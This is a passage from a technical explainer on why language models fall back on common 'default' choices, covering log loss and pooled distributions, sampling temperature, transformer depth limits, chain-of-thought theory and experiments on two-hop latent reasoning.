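# Why language models default to average choices, and what written reasoning changes

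## How a language model makes a choice, and what an average choice is

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text, one small piece after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them for stories, advice, plans and code. People often complain that the models make the usual choices. A character gets the name that such characters usually get, or a person with an unusual problem gets the advice that suits most people. Often the text already contains a fact that should have led to a different choice, sometimes many pages earlier, but the model's output doesn't reflect it.

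One explanation is that the right choice requires several steps of inference from distant context, and the model cannot complete them before it must produce the next word. Other explanations attribute the problem to what the model learned, or to how its developers trained it afterwards. Judging between these explanations requires understanding how a model chooses a word and what "average" can mean when the options are words.

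### From text to the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In its simplified example, the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program running the model picks one of these, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces a whole story, and no step changes an earlier token.

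One run of the network is called a forward pass. Most large models today are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, put the number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then updates the list at every position in the text. After the top layer, the network converts the final list into a score for each possible next token, and the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

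Within a layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier in the text. For the current position, it computes a weight for each earlier position, then adds up the information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired," "it" means the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would mean the road. The text up to "it" doesn't show which is meant, and in the textbook's illustration attention gives high weight to both "chicken" and "road".

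Attention can reach a token thousands of words back as directly as it reaches the previous one, so a model writing page thirty of a story can still use page one if the whole text fits into its input. But the number of layers is fixed, and each layer works on the output of the layer below. One forward pass can therefore perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, however hard the next word is to predict.

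One way to pick the next token is greedy choice, which always takes the most probable one. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers rarely use it with large models, because the text comes out generic and often repetitive. The usual method is sampling, a weighted draw in which "all" would come up 44 times in 100. But there are so many improbable tokens that plain sampling picks one fairly often, which makes the sentence odd. Developers therefore adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution by moving probability toward the tokens that already have the most. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy choice. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

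The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. It usually includes practice on example instructions and answers, then training on preferences, in which the model learns to favour responses that people or another model chose over ones they rejected. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems. Developers use this method to make reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer.

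### Hops, silent and written

Suppose a woman called Vera sits down in a café on page thirty of a story. On page one, the reader learned that Vera takes the same heart tablets as her grandmother and, a few lines later, that anyone on those tablets has to avoid caffeine. The reader has to infer that Vera must avoid caffeine, which takes two hops. A hop is one step of inference that links one fact to the next. The first hop links Vera to the tablets, and the second links the tablets to avoiding caffeine.

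A model can make the hops silently or in writing. Silent inference is called implicit reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes it as multi-hop inference that happens entirely in the network's hidden activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists faster output and lower cost among its advantages, because the model generates no tokens for intermediate steps.

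Written reasoning, or chain-of-thought, is intermediate reasoning that the model produces as text before the answer. Before continuing Vera's story, a model might write that she takes her grandmother's tablets and so cannot have caffeine. That sentence is then part of the input to every later forward pass. When the waiter arrives, the model can use the conclusion written a few lines up instead of making a two-hop inference from page one.

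### Why a pooled guess is the best guess

The way pretraining scores predictions determines what a model should do if it has not made the hops. The score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and rises steeply as the probability approaches zero.

Write *p*(*x*) for the true probability of each next token *x* in some context, and *q*(*x*) for the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss is the loss on each token, weighted by how often that token really comes next, and it splits into two parts:

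−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

The first part on the right is the entropy of *p*, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would face. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *q* from *p*, the amount added by giving the wrong probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states this identity for whole strings of text, and *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves it for next-token prediction averaged over all contexts. The entropy is a property of the text, so training can shrink only the divergence.

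So far there is no pull toward the common option at all. A model that minimises this loss should give the true probabilities for each context, however unusual the context is. The pull comes in when the model cannot tell two contexts apart, in the sense that the network arrives at the same output for both. Call the contexts A and B, and say that they make up shares *a* and *b* of the cases, with *a* + *b* = 1. One *q* now has to serve for both, and the expected loss becomes

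−*a* Σ *p*_A(*x*) log *q*(*x*) − *b* Σ *p*_B(*x*) log *q*(*x*) = −Σ [*a* *p*_A(*x*) + *b* *p*_B(*x*)] log *q*(*x*)

This is the earlier expression with the square bracket in place of *p*, so by the same argument, the best possible *q* equals the bracket. The bracket is the average of the probabilities in A and B, weighted by how often each occurs. This average is the pooled distribution, and its most probable option is the default choice.

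*Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) works this out for a model that sees only a fixed number of the most recent tokens. The best such a model can do is give the true probabilities averaged over all the text that might have come before its window. Its unavoidable loss from the missing context is the entropy of the next token given the short context minus the entropy given the full context. The same algebra applies when a fact is inside the window but the network fails to work out what follows from it, if the network gives the same output for contexts that differ in that fact.

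Some pooling is not a mistake, because what people write depends on beliefs about the world that are missing from the training text. A language model's target is therefore already an average over the worlds a writer might have had in mind. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) formalizes this. If page one had not mentioned the tablets, tea would be a good guess for Vera. A default choice becomes a mistake when the text contains enough information to rule it out.

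### Tea, coffee or water

In this invented example, characters who order a drink in a café choose tea 60% of the time across all stories, coffee 30% and water 10%. Characters who avoid caffeine, as page one implies Vera does, choose water 90% of the time, tea 7% and coffee 3%, because characters sometimes break their own rules. The next word in the original story is "water".

A model that makes the link gives "water" a probability of 0.9, so its loss, in natural logarithms, is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. A model that misses the link gives it the pooled probability of 0.1, so its loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The expected losses over all three drinks Vera might have ordered are 0.386 for the first model and 2.144 for the second. The first figure is entirely entropy. The difference of 1.758 is the divergence, which is the extra expected loss from using the pooled probabilities for Vera.

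The model without the link does best on average by giving water 10%, because that figure already accounts for how common people like Vera are. If it raised water to 50% as a hedge and split the rest between tea and coffee in the old proportion, it would do better on Vera but worse on nearly everyone else, and its average loss over all stories would rise from 0.90 to 1.27.

By the same arithmetic, learning a rare link can reduce the training loss very little. If one café story in twenty has a character who avoids caffeine, a model that learns to recognise those characters lowers its loss by 1.758 on each of them, but by only about 0.10 per drink averaged over all the stories, because the pooled guess was already nearly right in the other nineteen.

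The model that misses the link gives Vera tea on every run under greedy choice. Under sampling, it gives her tea six times in ten, coffee three times, and water once, by luck. The model that makes the link gives her water on every run under greedy choice and nine times in ten under sampling.

A real network might mix the two readings, with, say, 40% of the weight on the caffeine-free reading and 60% on the pooled one. Water then has probability 0.42 and tea 0.39, so greedy choice gives water. With 35% of the weight on the caffeine-free reading, tea is again the more likely drink. A small difference inside the network can therefore change the choice a reader sees, and a single wrong drink is poor evidence that the fact on page one had no effect.

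### What "average" means here

The popular version of this idea is looser. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argued that one way for a program to fill in the choices its user did not make is to "take an average of the choices that other writers have made". He called the result the least interesting choices possible. This is often a fair description of the output, but it needs two corrections. First, the model averages the probabilities of options such as tea, coffee and water, rather than blending the options themselves, and then outputs one ordinary option, usually the most common. Second, it averages only over the contexts it fails to separate, not over all writers. Chiang treats style mimicry, in which the user asks for the manner of a particular author, as a different method, but such a request is just a more specific context, which leaves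 the model a smaller pool to average over.

The arithmetic mean does appear in other kinds of neural network. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports experiments in which predictions moved closer to one constant answer as the inputs became less like the training data. That constant was often close to the best answer a network could give without using its input. The best constant is the mean for a network trained to predict a quantity with squared error, and the overall frequency of each option (the pooled distribution) for one trained with log loss.

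*Exactness at Inference* (2026) limits the finding: networks that predict an unbounded quantity from a few inputs, without the normalising steps that keep internal values in range, produce extreme values instead. A language model's output cannot do that, because its probabilities have to sum to one. The paper also describes falling back on a default as in some respect the more dangerous failure, since people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling answer than an extreme one. Vera's cup of tea is a fair example, as most readers would not question it. Still, these results concern unfamiliar inputs, and café scenes are very common in fiction. The results show that networks fall back on defaults, but not that a language model does so because it missed an inference.

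*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that an answer's probability as a piece of text would influence language models even on tasks with exactly one right answer, such as forming an acronym from a list of words. The argument was that training a model to predict the next word of Internet text affects everything it does afterwards. If so, models should lean towards common options whenever they have a weak grasp of the information that should decide the choice, not only in open-ended work like fiction.

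### Fit and variety

People who call a model's choices "average" may mean that they don't fit the context, or that they lack variety, with the same choice recurring across repeated answers or different models. The café example separates these two faults. In the table, the chance of water stands for fit, and the chance that two runs give Vera different drinks stands for variety.

| Model | How it picks | Chance of water | Chance that two runs differ |
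|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the link | Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| Misses the link | Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 2% | 35% |
| Misses the link | Sampling, temperature 1 | 10% | 54% |
| Misses the link | Sampling, temperature 2 | 19% | 63% |
| Makes the link | Sampling, temperature 1 | 90% | 18% |
| Makes the link | Greedy | 100% | 0% |

Sampling from the pooled distribution gives plenty of variety but almost no fit, because the drink changes from run to run without any influence from page one. Sharpening the same distribution gives tea nearly every time, so the output lacks variety as well as fit. The model that links the drink to page one also has little variety, but this is because its choices fit the story. When the context settles which drink is right, the model should give the same answer every time.

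This is why a higher temperature is a weak remedy for bland choices. At temperature 2, the chance that Vera orders water rises to 19%, but it rises equally for every other character the model cannot distinguish from her, including those with no reason to turn down a coffee. Fitting choices to characters can also produce variety across stories. A model that reads each character correctly and then chooses greedily will give Vera water and her neighbour tea, while a greedy model that pools them will give both tea. Two models from different companies may well make the same choices if they were trained on much the same web text and pool the same contexts.

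The derivation applies only to a model that minimises log loss, as pretraining does. Training on preferences rewards the responses people like best, and people can prefer a response far more often than it appears in human writing. After post-training, the probabilities may therefore no longer match the pooled ones, and a model may give the same drink every time, even in a story where any of the three would do.

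### Four explanations

The explanations for default choices make different predictions about fit and variety. If models compute too little before each word, fit should worsen as the number of hops grows and recover when the model writes out the steps, while sampled choices stay about as varied as the pooled distribution. If training rarely teaches models to combine distant facts, fit should be poor even when the network has enough layers to link them, and practice on such links should improve fit without necessarily changing variety. If preference training narrows the choices, variety should drop between the pretrained model and the finished assistant, even where many choices would fit the context. That would explain the sameness readers notice in model-written stories. If strong surface cues outweigh the deciding fact, as when a model recommends walking to a car wash because it is close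 by, fit should fail mainly where a familiar cue suggests the wrong answer, and repeated runs should tend to give the same wrong answer.

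## The view that models compute too little before each word

On this view, a model serves Vera tea because it runs out of layers before it connects her with the caffeine rule. Each layer works only on the output of the layer below, so a conclusion that first forms at layer 20 on page one can feed only layers 21 and higher on page thirty. In a 40-layer model, a chain of dependent steps between the prompt and the next token can therefore pass through at most 40 layers, however long the text is.

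A model can run out of layers while following a chain of lookups. In another invented story, Vera leaves her spare key with Tom on page 2. Tom gives it to Ines on page 9, and Ines gives it to Paul on page 14. On page 30 Vera is locked out and phones somebody. Most characters in her position phone a locksmith, but Vera should phone Paul. Suppose that the model only starts to follow the key on page 30, and that each lookup takes four layers. A ten-layer model finds Tom by layer 4 and Ines by layer 8, which leaves two layers, too few to find Paul. It still has to produce a next word, and the locksmith may well be the most probable choice.

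If the model first writes that Tom got the key, "Tom" becomes part of the input. The next forward pass receives that token at the first layer, so it can use all ten layers to find what Tom did with the key. The model writes "Ines" and then, after another lookup, "Paul". A chain of thirty handovers would take more written tokens but no more layers.

A written token carries little information back to the first layer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) analyses Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, in detail. The model's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, so one written token carries at most 18 bits, while the internal list at each position holds 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each. But writing a token is the only way a standard transformer can send a result from its top layer to its bottom one.

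### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists study limits of this kind with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as inputs get longer and their size grows at most polynomially with input length.

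In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that the numbers inside the network have a precision of order log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens, and that the calculations within each layer need little memory. TC⁰ is widely conjectured to be smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If it is, such a transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations, or always tell whether a set of if-then rules can hold together, once the input is long enough. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond anything practical, so rounding does not cause it.

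Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the way a transformer handles all positions in a text at once. This parallelism is also the transformer's main attraction, because it lets developers train the network on enormous amounts of data. The two researchers speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

Written steps remove much of the restriction. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that have a fixed number of layers, use a fixed number of bits per value, and round after every operation. Without written steps, these models fall within AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates and cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. With *T* written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve.

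The proof constructs a model in which each written token is the output of one gate in a circuit. To write the next token, the model uses attention to fetch that gate's two inputs from the prompt or from tokens it has already written, then combines them. Each result becomes input for later steps, so the circuit can have any depth. The construction needs internal lists of numbers that grow with the logarithm of the input's length, and it may use different weights for each input length. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

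Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems that seem to require many steps in a row. In one, the model had to work out the combined result of a series of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing. Models that wrote out each intermediate arrangement could solve the task once they had a small minimum number of layers.

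Training on written steps also shows a model more correct intermediate answers, which might have explained the gain. To check, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without using them as input. On the serial problems, models that could use their results as input always did better, and the advantage was very large in shallow networks. Li and colleagues connect this with an earlier experiment in which a model wrote as many dots before its answer as the working would have needed, and did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave the model extra forward passes but no intermediate results to use in them.

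The number of written steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that the model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can track any process with a fixed set of states, such as the five cups. With a polynomial number of steps, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P. The gains assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. Short chains add little in this theory because they have so few possible contents that a wide enough circuit can try them all at once. Ten yes-or-no steps, for example, have only 1,024 possible outcomes.

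### Facts in layers already passed

A model can also fail even when it has many layers left, if the fact it needs next is stored in layers that the computation has already passed. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for this problem in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), which tested six open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. Their prompts combined two facts, as in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this prompt, the model has to recall from its weights that John Lennon performed the song, and then that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono.

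To see where each step happened, the researchers copied the internal list from one layer into a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the list encoded. John Lennon typically appeared in the lower layers, at the last word of "the performer of Imagine". Yoko Ono appeared later, in the middle and upper layers at the end of the question. The lower layers evidently hold facts that answer the first part of the question, but the fact that answers the second part has to be in the layers above. If it isn't there, the model can identify Lennon but can't look up his wife.

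The researchers then tried a repair called back-patching. They selected questions on which a model answered each half correctly on its own but got the whole wrong. They recorded the internal list at a higher layer, ran the same question again, and put the recorded list into a lower layer at the same position. This sends the half-finished result through some of the same layers again without changing any weights. For between 32% and 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the position, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer. The figure was about 57% for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, so the problem remained even with 80 layers.

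This is good evidence that repeating part of the computation can help, but the percentages are generous. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer, and a question counted as a success if patching worked for any one of them. In Llama 2 13B, the successes clustered at patches into lower layers, as the explanation predicts. The timing evidence is weaker because intermediate answers such as John Lennon appeared later on average in failed questions than in successful ones in only four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

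Some of the failures may also have a different cause. In 33% to 65% of the failed questions, the researchers could decode the correct final answer from inside the model. The decoding prompt gives the list extra layers of processing, so it may have completed some answers itself. But a model can also compute the correct answer and still score another one higher. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, in *Back Attention*, traced many failures to the stage at which the model extracts the information specified by the relation. According to Pan and colleagues' account of this work, the intermediate person, such as Lennon, can end up with a higher score than the correct answer. Yu and colleagues improved accuracy by giving lower layers access to higher-layer results from other positions, which is close to making back-patching a permanent part of the network.

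### Counting the steps

The number of layers only roughly measures how much a model can compute before each word, because designers do not agree on what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed a finer measure, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted to know how much reasoning a model could do without any of it appearing in its chain-of-thought. Opaque serial depth is the largest number of operations a model can carry out one after another before it produces something a person can interpret, such as a written token.

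To calculate it, they break the computation into operations on one or two numbers and count the operations along the longest path. Multiplying two numbers counts as one step. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because the machine can add them in pairs at the same time. Finding the shallowest circuit for a whole network is usually impractical, so they count the steps in a known circuit and report the result as an upper bound.

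Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds, and again sets negative results to zero, which takes 4 steps. The output unit multiplies and adds in two rounds, which takes 3 steps and brings the total depth to 9.

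For Google's Gemma 3 models at their longest inputs, the same method gives 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length of a story therefore adds only 20 to the number of steps the largest model can do before the next word, no matter how many more facts it has to connect.

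These thousands of steps are not thousands of inferences. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, use a variant of the measure that counts any function of two 32-bit values as one step. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, internal lists of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, they estimate the depth as

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, lists of 1,152 numbers and a limit of 32,768 tokens, so the estimate is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. The researchers' detailed count is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 under the other rule. Of the 76 steps per layer in the estimate, 59 come from the two logarithms, which mostly reflect adding up long lists of numbers. A single hop may use up one layer or several, so a depth of 1,954 still leaves room for only a small number of hops in a row.

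Depth per token has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and they estimate that ordinary scaling would double depth only every three to four years. OpenAI's chief scientist says the computation in its frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times per token, could increase depth quickly, but so far developers have mostly added serial computation by having models write more. If depth alone decided how many hops a model could make without writing them out, that ability should have improved about as slowly as depth has.

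Unlike models that write from left to right, DiffusionGemma fills a stretch of text with random tokens and then revises the whole stretch over as many as 48 rounds, so a later word can still change an earlier one. Between rounds it passes on a draft and lists of numbers. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a depth of 23,571 if people can interpret what passes between rounds. If people cannot, the depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the related Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which cuts the larger figure to about a third.

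The choice between those figures matters a great deal to someone monitoring the model's reasoning, but the larger one is relevant here because whether a person could have read the draft doesn't affect the quality of a word. If too little computation causes default choices, DiffusionGemma should make fewer of them than Gemma 4 when neither writes out its reasoning, provided it has learned to use the extra rounds for inference. Early checks by Engels and colleagues give little evidence that it has. The intermediate drafts were mostly guesses at the final words and showed little sign of reasoning from one round to the next.

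### Hidden allegory in stories

The essayist Gwern applied the depth argument to fiction in the Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, which discussed a contest for AI-written stories. Another commenter said each entry had to come from a single prompt, without editing. Gwern read many of the entries as hidden allegories about being an AI chatbot. In "The Tallyman", for example, a creature that collects debts cannot break its own rules, even when it seems to regret them. But Gwern doubted that such allegories could be very rich, because there was just "not enough serial depth for hidden computation and global revision".

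This is a reader's judgement, not a measurement, and others in the thread could not find the moral Gwern saw in the story. The reasoning behind it is sound but limited. An allegory needs two stories that fit together, and only one of them is on the page. The model can build on the visible story by rereading it from the first layer up. But what it has worked out about the hidden story exists only in its internal lists, which later passes can read only in layers above the one that produced them. The model also cannot go back to an early scene to add a detail that the ending turns out to need.

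The single-prompt rule, as the commenter describes it, may have allowed a model to plan in its chain-of-thought before it began the story. If a model did so, it could have developed the allegory over thousands of tokens. If so many entries do share one allegory, a shortage of steps might explain why the allegory is thin, but its recurrence is a lack of variety and needs a separate explanation.

### Whether ordinary choices reach the limit

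The theorems concern models that must answer every input correctly, however long the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is small. The theory also treats a depth of 10 and a depth of 1,000 alike, provided that the depth stays fixed as the input grows. This is why a short chain-of-thought adds so little in the theory, although in practice one written sentence about the tablets could settle Vera's order. The theorems prove that a limit exists without showing that choosing her drink exceeds it.

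Many chains also need far fewer layers than they have links, because a model can start combining links while it is reading. In the story of the key, the position on page 9 can combine "Vera to Tom" with "Tom to Ines" to get "Vera to Ines". In the same layers, the position on page 14 can combine "Tom to Ines" with "Ines to Paul" to get "Tom to Paul". One more round joins "Vera to Tom" to "Tom to Paul", which locates the key. Each round can double the length of chain that a position covers.

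*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough for a chain of *k* lookups. That is 5 layers for 8 lookups and 11 layers for 1,000. If a conjecture from complexity theory holds, narrow transformers cannot do much better, because their depth must grow at least in proportion to log *k*. The proof shows that a network could take this shortcut, but a trained model may still follow the links one at a time.

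The shortcut also works only if the links are in the text. The question about "Imagine" never mentions John Lennon, so there is no earlier position where the model could have looked up his wife. It has to identify Lennon first and then look up his wife in a later layer that holds that fact. Vera's drink involves both kinds of link. When the model reads the caffeine rule on page one, it can work out that the rule applies to her, and on page thirty it only has to retrieve that conclusion. But the fact that tea contains caffeine comes from the model's weights, and the model has to retrieve it in a layer early enough to affect the choice.

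Many everyday choices probably need no more than two or three hops like these. The models in the back-patching experiment had 32 to 80 layers and still failed at two hops, even though they could recall each fact separately. The order in which the layers hold the facts explains this better than a shortage of layers does, and training determines that order. If a model learned each fact in the layers where it needs it, it should be able to make the second hop without written reasoning or extra layers.

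## The view that training rarely teaches models to combine distant facts

A network can have enough layers to make two inferences in sequence without having learned to do so. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of human-written text, which mostly keeps closely related things together. A leaflet about heart tablets lists the drinks to avoid, and a café scene mentions tea, but few texts mention a character's tablets thirty pages before that character orders a drink. On this view, a model has Vera order tea because its training seldom required it to connect facts like these.

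### Facts that never appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) asked in *Why think step by step?* why reasoning in steps helps when it adds no new information about the world. One of their examples is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages on countries rarely describe the climate of the capital. A model trained on Wikipedia can therefore learn both facts well without often seeing France and an oceanic climate mentioned together.

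Their theorem makes this precise for a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Every variable takes one of *k* values. A training example shows the values of two neighbouring variables, and no example ever shows two variables that are further apart. The model minimises

*R*(*q*) = *H*(*p*, *q*) + *H*(*u*, *q*)

where *H* is the expected log loss, *p* is the distribution of the training examples and *u* gives every possible sequence the same probability. The term with *p* is the ordinary pretraining loss. The term with *u* pulls each prediction slightly towards equal probabilities, and it alone determines what the model predicts where there are no data.

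For neighbouring variables, both terms apply, and the best prediction mixes the true probability with 1/*k*. For variables that never appear together, only the term with *u* applies, so direct prediction gives every value a probability of 1/*k*, whatever the other variable's value is.

The alternative is to go through the variables in between. For a chain of three, A, B and C, this means using

*P*(C | A) = Σ *P*(C | B) *P*(B | A)

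with the sum running over the values of B. The model has learned both factors on the right, though imperfectly. The chained estimate comes out as λ times the true probability plus (1 − λ)/*k*, for some λ between 0 and 1, so its error is only 1 − λ times the error of direct prediction. The proof needs one more condition, that the probabilities of moving between values sum to one over the starting values as well as over the final ones.

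Suppose each variable is 0 or 1 and copies the one before it with probability 0.9. If A is 1, then C is 1 with probability 0.82. Direct prediction gives 0.5, an error of 0.32. Now suppose the model's prediction for each neighbour is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the true probability and 10% on 0.5. It then puts the chance of each copy at 0.86, and chaining the two steps gives 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76, which reduces the error to 0.06.

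This argument does not depend on the number of layers. The theorem is about the best of all possible probability distributions, so a network of unlimited depth trained to the same optimum would also give 0.5.

Equal odds, however, would give Vera tea, coffee and water a third of the time each, which is not quite a default choice. Prystawski and colleagues found that trained transformers instead tend towards the overall frequency of each value (the pooled distribution), which would make tea the most likely choice. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain this.

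The researchers observed this in an experiment with ten random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. For each network, they trained a ten-layer transformer from scratch on a million samples, each listing only variables from one small neighbourhood. They never let 25 pairs of strongly related variables appear together in a sample. When the trained models had to predict one member of such a pair from the other, they came closer to the true probability if they first generated values for the variables in between. The models did about as well when they chose those variables themselves as when the researchers supplied an ideal list. Generating irrelevant variables did not help, so the benefit did not come from the extra text alone.

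The benefit depended on the training data. Models that saw nearly all the variables at once gained almost nothing from intermediate steps. Another group saw neighbourhoods drawn from the wrong network, whose variables mostly had no influence on each other, so these models had no reliable links to chain. Their direct guesses were the closest to the overall frequencies, with a mean squared difference of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with about 0.12 for models trained on the right neighbourhoods. Models with good local knowledge did not simply revert to the overall frequencies, and the tendency to do so was strongest in models that had learned least about how the variables are related.

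Prystawski and colleagues averaged over ten reasoning chains. With only one or two, the error was larger than for direct prediction, because a single chain uses only one value for each intermediate variable, and that value may be wrong.

### Invented spouses and birthplaces

When a model is trained on real text, nobody outside the developer can be sure which facts it has seen together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing 693 triplets of two people and a city. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question is which city Russ's spouse was born in.

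For 450 of the triplets, which the researchers call demonstrated, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without a chain-of-thought, to give the models a chance to learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents, and were tested on the two-hop questions. With 30 wordings of each item, the training data came to 68,580 questions and answers. The researchers used it to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

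All four models learned the single facts and could generally combine them in a chain-of-thought. Without one, their accuracy on the 243 test triplets was at chance. A model can give the right city more probability without ranking it first, so the researchers also measured the loss for Llama and Qwen. The loss was no lower for the correct answers than for the same answers shuffled among the questions. The models had learned to reply with a city, but who Russ was did not help them favour the right one.

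The back-patching results suggested that such failures happen because the second fact sits in layers the computation has already passed. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts landed in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. To force the right order, they also trained only the lower layers of Llama, up to layer 12, on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then all the layers on the two-hop questions, and ran this cycle twice. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. The right order was evidently not enough, although training in stages also weakened the recall of single facts, which makes the test less clean.

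Another attempt added a training signal that rewarded the network for representing Hay at layer 10 when it processed "Russ's spouse". The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

However, Llama could combine facts under other conditions. When the marriage and the birthplace always appeared in the same training document, it answered some two-hop questions correctly without a chain-of-thought. It also answered some without fine-tuning when the prompt included both facts, mixed in with those of ten other triplets.

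The most informative success came from combining an invented fact with a natural one, which Llama could have learned in pretraining. For example, the researchers taught Llama that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, then asked who created that language, which Llama already knew. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without a chain-of-thought. It knew only about 65% of the natural facts when asked directly, so it answered more than 20% of the questions it had the knowledge to answer.

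No training document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model cannot have memorised the answer. The result also shows that Llama's 32 layers are sometimes enough for two hops through facts stored in the weights. The failures on fully invented triplets cannot come from ignorance of the individual facts or lack of practice with the question format. The same-document result rules out less, because when a name and a city always appear in the same document, a model may learn to associate them directly, without using the spouse.

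Vera's case resembles the successes more than the failures, since it joins facts in the prompt to a very common natural fact. Models performed at chance when both facts were recent additions from separate documents, and newer models answer many more two-hop questions about real people and places. The training view therefore gives less reason to expect her cup of tea than to expect mistakes that depend on joining two obscure facts.

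### A fact learned in one form and needed in another

Balesni and colleagues suspected a mismatch in how the network represents the person who links two facts. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the network to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning that Hay was born in Showing trains it to look up a city when it reads "Hay" as an input. To combine the two facts without written reasoning, the network needs one internal representation of Hay that works for both. A chain-of-thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it.

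In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a version of this idea in an eight-layer transformer. They trained it from scratch on 40,000 invented single facts and 273,600 two-hop combinations, but left 5% of the single facts out of every combination. The trained model could use one of these isolated facts as the first hop, but performed near chance whenever an isolated fact was the second hop.

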